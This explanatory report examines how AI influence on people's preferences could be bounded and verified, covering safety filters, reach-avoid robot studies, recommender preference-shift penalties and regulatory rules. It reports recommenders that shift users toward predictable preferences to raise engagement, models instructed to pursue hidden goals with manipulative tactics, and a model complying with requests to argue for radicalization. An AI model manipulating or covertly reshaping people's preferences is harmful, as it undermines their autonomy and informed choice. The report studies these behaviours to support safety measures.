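- The intervention scheme lets the action through if it passes the check, and otherwise replaces it with the fallback's action or with the smallest change that passes.

Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem that if the starting state passes this filter's check, the interaction never enters the failure set, whatever policy the AI follows and whatever the person does within the assumed range. This guarantee would be very useful for an influence bound, because an auditor would not have to work out the AI's goals.

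The theorem requires the monitor to predict correctly whether the fallback will work. It still holds if the fallback is weak, but the safe set is smaller and the filter intervenes more often. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a practical version of the check. The filter simulates taking an action and then following the fallback for a fixed number of steps, and accepts the action only if the system avoids failure and ends in a set where the fallback can keep it indefinitely.

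The theorem also covers only the failures that the AI infers. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish these from the true failure set, which includes states where a person is injured, financially ruined, socially ostracized or psychologically harmed. In their example, a chatbot harms a user with a racist remark but doesn't detect the effect, and the theorem would still hold. Their framework defines failure by critical needs rather than preferences. However, its description of the person includes beliefs and intentions, so designers could add a limit on preferences to the failure set.

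### Computing the safe set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds V by working backwards. The value of a state is either its present margin or the best value the AI can guarantee from the next step onwards, whichever is smaller:

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of the min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) }.

The calculation starts with V = ℓ and repeats until V stops changing. Biel's method of discarding unsafe states round by round follows the same logic.

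The traditional method stores V at points on a grid. With 100 points per dimension, one opinion needs 100 values and six opinions need a trillion. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) give six dimensions as the usual limit and use a neural network to solve a 14-dimensional problem.

A neural network's estimate of V may be wrong, so it gives no guarantee by itself. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) describes a way to test such an estimate. Researchers sample starting states from the learned safe set, simulate what follows and count the failures. The binomial calculation from the holdout method then bounds the share of starting states in the set that lead to failure, provided the simulator is accurate.

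Control barrier functions avoid computing V. The designer proposes a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, then limits how fast it may fall. A common rule for systems that move in steps is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ)h(present state), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

If h = 0.45 − x and γ = 0.5, each article can at most halve the reader's remaining distance to the ceiling of 0.45. When the reader is at 0.44, the filter now allows articles up to 0.49 instead of 0.54. It begins to restrict the feed when the reader reaches about 0.31 instead of 0.389. A persistent feed can still bring the reader arbitrarily close to 0.45, but more slowly.

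A suitable h is hard to find because every state in the safe set must have a permitted input that satisfies the rule. With pushes of 0.06, h = 0.45 − x fails this test. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) constructs h from a controlled invariant set, but the designer has to find that set first.

### Robots that plan with their own influence

Most tests of these methods involve robots, whose movements can change what people nearby do. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, simulated a robot arm and a human arm reaching for two mugs and two bottles on a table. The simulated person often switched to a mug if the robot was going for a bottle, and the other way round. The robot learned by playing a reach-avoid game, in which it had to reach an object without ever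 colliding with the person. The researchers ran 1,000 trials for each assumption about the person:

| Assumption during training | Collisions | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person may make any physically possible movement | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| The person moves roughly as predicted | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| The person responds to the robot's plan roughly as predicted | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

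A robot with no safety method collided in 28.5% of trials. The robot was about a quarter faster when it took its own influence into account than when it used an ordinary prediction, and its slightly higher collision rate could be due to chance. When the researchers replaced the person with one who always went for the robot's object, the collision rate doubled to 3.8%.

The doctoral thesis *Influence-Aware Safety for Human-Robot Interaction* (Pandya, 2025) extends this approach to people using language models. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to act as both monitor and fallback for other models. In simulated driving, it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for the best of five general-purpose models used without further training and 85.2% for a filter with full access to the simulator's state. But the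 monitor recognized only 56% of the actions that led to failure, because it overestimated how well the fallback could recover.

In another test, the filter advised a simulated driver played by a language model. It intervened only when the driver's intended move looked dangerous, and it cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. The researchers supplied the correct maneuver, so the filter only had to choose wording that the driver would follow. For a driver who responded only to urgent advice, it stressed the danger and wrote the instruction in capital letters, and the failure rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%.

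This filter protects people from a crash by influencing what they do. A filter that protects preferences has less freedom to persuade, because its corrections act on the preferences themselves.

Pandya's thesis covers influence within single interactions and leaves repeated ones to future work. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues studied repeated encounters with real people in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*. A simulated autonomous car was designed to make human drivers slow down or give way, on the assumption that they would always respond the same way. The 45 online participants and 10 people at a driving simulator learned to ignore or anticipate the car over 36 encounters.

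The researchers then tested robots that accounted for such learning. Eleven people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone that switched unpredictably between pressing on and giving way. This drone had to back off less than one that assumed people's responses were fixed. In a further study, each of 20 drivers met three versions of the car 60 times. The version that modeled how drivers adapt kept its influence, while the version that assumed fixed responses lost it, even with random noise added to its movements.

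These studies are small, and the statistical test in the drone study counted crossings by the same person as separate observations. Still, an auditor who tested only a fixed policy might see its influence fade and wrongly conclude that people had become hard to influence.

### A worst-case person or a predicted one

A filter has to assume how strongly people respond. If the news reader is at 0.44 and gives each article a weight b, the filter can allow articles up to 0.44 + 0.01/b. A filter that assumes b = 0.1 therefore allows articles up to 0.54. If the true weight is 0.2, an article at 0.54 moves the reader to 0.46, outside the interval.

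The worst case is b = 1, where the reader adopts each article's position. With a filter designed for this case, no reader who updates by averaging will leave the interval, but the filter allows only articles between 0.15 and 0.45. Even a reader in the middle of the interval would never see a strong argument on either side of the issue.

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, measured a similar trade-off for a robot meeting a pedestrian head-on in 100 simulated runs. With a filter that ignored uncertainty about the pedestrian, the robot always reached its goal but collided in 16 runs. With a fixed margin for the whole encounter, it never collided but reached its goal in only 14 runs. Adjusting the margin to the situation gave 2 collisions and 78 successes.

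The paper's guarantee covers one time step. For a chatbot, a 99% guarantee per message would leave only a 37% chance of preferences staying in the safe set for 100 messages if failures were independent.

Predictions can also fail in situations that rarely appear in the training data. Nakamura and Bansal simulated a car approaching an intersection at 21 meters per second, where another driver began a U-turn. The car's model predicted that the other driver would stay still or move slowly. The car detected the danger about 10 meters before the stop line and crashed. In another run, the car allowed for a wider range of movements as soon as the other driver deviated from the prediction. It then detected the danger 52 meters before the line and stopped. They chose this case because the model was likely to predict it badly, so the result does not show how often such failures occur.

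Hu's filter, by contrast, begins with several hypotheses about a person and drops those that become unlikely, which lets it act less cautiously. In the example, a car has to infer whether someone crossing the road is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, who can move up to four times as fast. A simulated adversary learned to move in ways that kept the car's inference uncertain. Hu certifies the filter only where its inferences should be reliable, which gives a larger certified safe set than a test that ignores their reliability.

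Nakamura and Bansal's correction depends on quick feedback. A car can detect within moments that another driver has not moved as predicted. A chatbot could detect a wrong prediction about someone's preferences only after those preferences had changed, and perhaps only from an ambiguous reply.

### What changes when the protected state is a preference

A filter for preferences has to rely on an estimate, whereas a robot can measure its distance from a person. A survey answer of 0.3 is in the middle of the safe interval, but with the survey error used earlier, the reader's true opinion could be above or below the interval.

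Preferences also have many dimensions, and a grid with 100 points for each of ten preferences would need 10²⁰ values. Neural networks avoid the grid, but Pandya and colleagues (2025) note that their training method needs simulators that reliably show when a failure has occurred, which many uses of AI agents still lack. For preferences, such a simulator would again rely on a model of how people respond.

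Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, come closest to a filter for a hidden mental state. They divide a user's relationship with a chatbot into five stages:

1. using it as a tool
2. attributing thoughts and feelings to it
3. adapting to its perceived social role
4. emotional attachment that extends into daily life
5. displacement of human relationships.

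The system estimates the stage from the user's messages and chooses among five kinds of reply, such as reinforcing companionship or maintaining boundaries. It allows a reply only if at least one plan beginning with that reply satisfies

P(no harmful stage during the next L turns) ≥ 1 − δ

under every candidate model of the user. Each plan switches to a protective fallback after its first few turns. This lets the system reject a reply that seems harmless but leaves no sufficiently safe continuation. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that current content classifiers do not ensure that a conversation stays within a safe set from one turn to the next.

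Picano and Niyato tested the method on simulated users and used real messages only to check whether the system could extract signs of the relationship. In the simulations, planning ahead reduced harm when protective replies had little effect, while remaining about as useful as a filter that used only past turns. The bound covers only the next L turns, so risk can accumulate over a long relationship.

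The method assumes that a protective reply is always available. Its efficient check also assumes that the same kind of reply is the most protective at every stage and under every candidate model. A reply that sets boundaries might help one user and distress another, and the method cannot detect this if none of its candidate models allows for it.

No fallback is known to be neutral for a preference. An article that fully opposes the news reader's view pulls them back, but under biased assimilation it could push them further away. An article that matches someone's view might entrench it. If the chatbot refuses to answer, the person may turn to a source with a stronger slant. Dean and Morgenstern's mixtures of items can hold preferences still, but only if people behave as their model assumes. Refusing to act can be dangerous in driving too, as Pandya and colleagues (2025) point out, but engineers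 can at least test what happens when a car brakes.

One way around this is to protect the distance from the baseline instead of the opinion itself. Suppose a reference feed would show article r(t), and the reader would receive the same outside pushes with either feed. The gap d between the reader's actual opinion and the baseline then follows

d(t+1) = 0.9d(t) + 0.1(u(t) − r(t)).

The reader's friends exert the same pushes under both feeds, so these cancel out of the gap. A filter can therefore hold the gap below 0.15 by switching to the reference feed whenever the next article would break the limit. After the switch, the gap shrinks by a tenth per step. This method treats the reference feed as neutral by definition. The cancellation fails if the AI also influences the reader's friends, because their pushes then differ between the feeds. Under biased assimilation, the gap could keep growing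 even after the switch.

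## Whether a bound on influence can be a verifiable safety constraint

A filter can hold a reader within 0.15 of their baseline, but anyone who wants to check such a limit first needs to know exactly what it rules out. A promise that an AI moves people by at most ε could mean any of three things:

- Average limit: |E_π[x] − E_π₀[x]| ≤ ε. Under the AI's policy π, people's average preference state stays within ε of the average under the reference policy π₀.
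- Coverage limit: P_π(|x − x_b| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α. At least a share 1 − α of people stay within ε of their own baseline, x_b.
- Capability limit: |x − x_b| ≤ ε for every permitted sequence of inputs. No policy that uses those inputs can move anyone further.

Suppose ε is 0.2, and all readers start at 0.5 and would stay there without the feed:

| Feed and readers | Average limit | Coverage limit | Capability limit |
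|---|---|---|---|
| Unanchored readers; the feed flips a coin for each and moves them up or down by 0.3 | Met | Broken | Broken |
| Unanchored readers; the feed always matches their opinion | Met | Met | Broken |
| Readers with the anchor used earlier; any feed | Met | Met | Met (at most 0.125) |

Only the capability limit is sure to survive a change of policy, provided the permitted inputs and the way people respond stay the same.

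### The bounded-influence constraint

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit of the average kind. They measure how far preferences have diverged at time t by

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ(t)], E_π₀[θ(t)]),

where d is a distance suited to the form of the preferences. A policy is admissible only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

B is a budget for total influence up to time T, and δ_max is a limit at each step.

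Because the constraint compares expected states, the coin-flipping feed passes even if B and δ_max are both zero. Averaging each person's distance from their own baseline would catch it, since every reader ends up 0.3 away. If that average is m, at most a fraction m/t of people moved further than t, so an average of 0.05 means at most a quarter moved by more than 0.2. But calculating the average requires each person's own baseline, which a control group can't supply.

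The budget counts how long a shift lasts as well as its size. Keeping a reader 0.1 from the baseline for 20 steps uses 2 units, as much as keeping them 0.4 away for five. Over an unlimited period, any finite budget rules out every permanent shift. A shift also keeps using the budget after the AI stops causing it. When the feed returns to the reference articles, the unanchored reader's gap shrinks by a tenth per step, so a gap of 0.1 uses 1 unit in total, 0.1 in the current step and 0.9 in later steps. A filter that enforced the budget would therefore have to reserve nine times the current gap.

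Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change. As written, it limits the distance from the baseline at each moment, so an AI could move the full δ_max in one step. Limiting speed would require a cap on how much that distance changes between steps.

### Predicting and penalizing shifts

To apply the constraint before deployment, a platform has to forecast preferences under a policy that nobody has used yet. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, make such forecasts from records platforms already keep of the items shown and chosen.

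One method trains a neural network to estimate a user's preferences from the user's history. An assumed choice rule turns those preferences into a probability for each item on offer, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities match real choices. To test a new recommender, the method lets it select items, simulates the user's choice, adds the items and the choice to the history, and repeats.

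They then compare the forecast with "safe shifts", changes in preferences that the designers are willing to trust. One option is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the change that would occur under a recommender that shows random items. The distance from a safe shift is

D = the sum over t of E[ q(t)·u(t) − q(t)·u_safe(t) ],

where q is the chosen item, u is the user's preferences under the new recommender and u_safe is their preferences under the safe shift. Each product is the value of the item to someone with those preferences.

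D doesn't count preference changes that leave the value of the chosen items the same. If every item has attributes (1, 0), a change in preferences from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −0.5) adds nothing to D, although the person has reversed their view of the second attribute.

The penalized recommender maximizes the sum of three scores for the chosen items, based on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences and the preferences they would have had with random items. Carroll and colleagues tested it on simulated users who tend to adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy. They set up the simulation so that a recommender could gain engagement by moving users to preferences that made them more predictable. The average scores over 1,000 simulated histories were:

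| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences with random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planning, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| No planning, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the planning recommender got the most engagement by showing items that users would not have valued at the start. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by 30%, which the paper calls a slight reduction. The researchers trained the penalized recommenders to maximize the total in the last column, so a higher total shows that the training worked but is not independent evidence that users' preferences changed for the better.

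The recommender that didn't plan ahead also shifted users' preferences, though less. A short planning horizon isn't a reliable safeguard, because clickbait can be the best choice for a system optimized only for the next click, since users lose trust later (Carroll et al., 2024).

The researchers also used the learned user model in place of the true one, both to train the planning recommender and to evaluate it. The estimated total was 7.17 for the version without a penalty, compared with a true total of 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalized version, compared with a true total of 15.52. The learned model therefore ranked the two correctly but roughly doubled the total for the more manipulative one. Such an error matters more for a limit than for a ranking, because a limit depends on the size of the shift.

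The results also depend on the baseline. Carroll and colleagues (2022) use random items to approximate a person's natural development, but a random feed reflects the platform's catalogue. Fifty random articles would move the unanchored reader from 0.3 to about 0.5 on average if the articles in the catalogue average 0.5, and to about 0.8 if they average 0.8. A feed that kept the reader at 0.3 would be 0.2 from the baseline in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so a platform could change what counts as safe by changing its catalogue.

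A penalty also doesn't cap influence, because a large enough gain in engagement can outweigh it. Even an AI that served only baseline preferences could change someone a great deal. In an example from the 2024 paper, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that served this ambition would encourage him to write, and he would dislike being a poet once he became one.

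### Teaching, therapy and doing nothing

Teachers and therapists change what people want, often at their request. Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. They describe a user, Charlie, who at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that kept following his initial preferences would encourage those patterns.

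One of their criteria tries to allow good influence without deciding in advance what is good. It accepts a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to a person in cognitive state θ. Everyone the person might become must therefore consider the policy at least as good as having no AI. Inaction always passes, because it is exactly as good as itself, and it may be the only policy that does. For Bob, who could become a conspiracy theorist, any policy that ever shows him conspiracy theories is worse than inaction by the standards of his natural state.

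The paper notes that a different story can make influence with the same mathematical structure seem desirable. Suppose a child hates piano lessons at first but would later be glad of them. If the numbers were the same as Bob's, the criterion would reject the lessons too.

Another of the paper's eight objectives forbids all influence by requiring preferences to follow the same probability distribution as they would if the AI did nothing. In most of the examples, doing nothing is then the AI's only optimal policy. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

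An influence bound with a positive allowance avoids the extreme result, since the AI may do anything that keeps people within the limit. Whether it leaves room for teaching depends on the baseline. Suppose the limit is 0.2, and a human tutor would raise a pupil's interest in mathematics by 0.35 while an AI tutor raises it by 0.40. The AI breaks the limit if the baseline is no tutoring, but not if it is the human tutor, as Kanwal and Tran suggest, because the two tutors' effects differ by only 0.05. With the human tutor as the baseline, an AI that did nothing would break the limit, because the pupil's interest would end up 0.35 below the baseline.

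Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that no intervention is a poor baseline when someone's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. A limit on distance from that baseline would then restrict help as much as harm.

### Permissible change and manipulation

Franklin and colleagues distinguish between preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation, based partly on how the change comes about. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that unconscious influence is wrong because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. On this view, manipulation and induced addiction are unacceptable, while learning and deliberate work on one's own character are acceptable. They also cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's test of whether the influence engages a person's capacity for reflective choice. Franklin and colleagues call on society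 to develop legal and ethical frameworks that define which changes are permissible.

Distance alone cannot make this distinction, because a forged traffic study would move the resident's support for the bypass from 0.3 to 0.8 just as a real one would. Kanwal and Tran therefore add a separate constraint on beliefs: the AI must not increase the expected error in factual beliefs that affect preferences. If the true chance that the bypass will cut traffic is 80%, the real study reduces the resident's error from 50 percentage points to zero. If it is 30%, the forged study raises the error from zero to 50 points. This constraint rules out the forgery, but it still allows an AI to frighten or flatter people without telling them anything false.

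Counting a model's manipulative tactics doesn't measure how much it influences people, either. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. In another, they gave it the goal without telling it to use those tactics, and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

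In the studies of public policy, an automated judge found tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's. Both versions changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did, but the difference between the two versions was not significant. Eliminating these tactics might therefore leave most of the influence in place. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that factual arguments were the most persuasive suggests the same.

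A rule against manipulation prohibits even small changes if they are produced in unacceptable ways, while a limit on how far preferences can move prohibits large changes even if every step was honest. Some people would reject the limit because honest arguments sometimes ought to change minds completely. The limit is easiest to defend where one system talks to millions of people, because a single error or bias could move all of them in the same direction.

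### Small steps, other systems and the choice of limit

Small steps can add up to a large shift if the baseline keeps resetting, as with the limit on each round of policy updates. Measuring from the user's first day solves this, but the baseline becomes more speculative every year, since nobody can say with much confidence what someone would have wanted after, for example, five years without any AI.

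Several systems can also each stay within a limit on influence but exceed it together. Suppose a reader gives a weight of 0.1 to each of three feeds, 0.3 to their first opinion and 0.4 to their current one. If the other two feeds stay fixed, each feed can move the reader's long-run opinion across 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, of the scale. Each feed meets a limit of 0.2, but together they can move the reader's opinion across half the scale. A regulator could divide one allowance among the systems a person uses. It would have to know which systems those are, which raises a privacy problem, or make every system's allowance small enough to keep the total within the limit even for people who use the most systems.

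Someone also has to choose the limit. Users could set their own, but Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper shows how this can go wrong. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either override what she wants now or make her first request useless.

The choice is harder still if the AI has influenced the second request. Kanwal and Tran propose another constraint, which requires that the person approve of what happened, given their preferences at the end of the period. If Bob were converted, he would satisfy this constraint because he would then approve of his conversion. If users may relax their own limits, doing so outside the conversation and after a delay would be safer, although the AI's influence may not have faded by then. A law could set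 an outer limit that no user can relax, but legislators would then have to decide how much change is too much.

### What a verifier could check

A limit that an outsider can check has to specify the preferences it covers, their scale, the baseline, the period and the people it protects. For example, it might say that after four weeks of use, at least 99% of adult users must be within 10 points of their baseline on each of 20 named policy questions. A company could offer three kinds of evidence:

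| Evidence | What a verifier can confirm | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof from a response model | No permitted inputs take the modeled person past the limit | Real people may respond differently |
| Statistical certificate | With stated confidence, most people stay within the set under the tested policy | The policy or the population may change, and individual baselines are estimates |
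| Runtime log | The AI sent only permitted inputs and the filter ran | The log may be incomplete, and it doesn't record people's preferences |

Only the proof addresses the capability limit, and a verifier can check its mathematics without trusting the company. The certificate addresses the coverage limit. The average limit is the easiest to test. If opinion changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial with 1,000 people in each group can estimate the average shift to within about 1.8 points.

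These kinds of evidence are more useful together. Suppose a company wants to show that its feed cannot move any unanchored reader by more than 0.2 on an issue during an election campaign, compared with showing them nothing on that issue. If nobody gives an article a weight above 0.1, two articles can move a reader by at most 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. A log can confirm that nobody received more than two, and an experiment can test the weights. If some readers actually give each article a weight of 0.2, two articles can move them by 0.36. The mathematics and the log are still correct, but the guarantee doesn't hold for those readers.

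The example also shows that guaranteeing a limit on influence restricts what the feed can cover. A third article would raise the bound to 0.27, so the feed would have to stop covering the issue after two. A chatbot would need a similar cap on how much it says about a subject, and a verifier would have to judge which messages concern that subject.

A certificate from one population may not apply to another. Akbulut and colleagues compared outcomes in India with those in the UK and the US and found significant differences in 22 of the 24 comparisons. The effects also varied by topic. On health, the model without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences.

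Some checks don't require measuring preferences. Franklin and colleagues mention "sludge audits", which look for design features that work against people's interests, such as needless friction. An auditor could use one to examine how an interaction is structured, for instance by counting the steps it takes to leave a companion chatbot. This would enforce a rule about how systems influence people without measuring the amount of influence.

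### European law and company rules

The EU's AI Act prohibits some forms of manipulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the prohibition applies only if four conditions all hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting behavior. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
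4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The law firm Freshfields explains that the European Commission's guidelines define significant harm broadly, to include physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* describes a companion rule for systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This rule offers some protection to groups when an average would hide the harm to them. National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual global turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, and the Commission recommends judging each case individually.

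The third condition uses the decision a person would otherwise have made as a baseline, but none of the conditions limits how far a belief or preference may move. The prohibition does not cover honest persuasion, however far it moves someone, or manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. The harm condition is also difficult to test before release. Akbulut and colleagues measured milder outcomes, such as choices about small bonus payments, because researchers cannot ethically cause real harm to participants.

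Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Its level for harmful manipulation describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be reasonably likely to cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. The definition does not quantify "substantially". The framework calls this level exploratory and says its risk assessments often involve some subjective analysis.

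The level resembles a capability limit in that it concerns what a model can do rather than what it usually does. But reaching it triggers a review and safeguards, so it does not cap how much the model may influence people. It also addresses misuse by people, not an AI that shifts preferences as a side effect of seeking engagement. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

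Google DeepMind does use measurements to apply the rule. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model manipulated people more effectively than a baseline without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models. The model did not reach the alert threshold, the point at which the company looks more closely at whether a model is near the critical level. The report's summary of results does not give the threshold's value.

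Akbulut and colleagues, whose studies give more detail on the methods behind that result, express effects as odds ratios, which don't translate directly into distances. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 on a 100-point scale, from opposing a policy to supporting it, is counted as changing position, as is someone who moves from 10 to 90. An odds ratio of 2 can also mean that the share of people who change position rises from 10% in the control group to 18% in the treated group, or from 50% to 67%. The researchers recorded beliefs on the full scale, so the same kind of study could test a limit in points if a rule set one.

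Outsiders can more easily test whether a model will try to persuade people, because the test doesn't require human participants to change their minds. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalization. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied. Gemini 3 Pro, which had stayed below its developer's alert threshold for manipulation, complied with almost every request.
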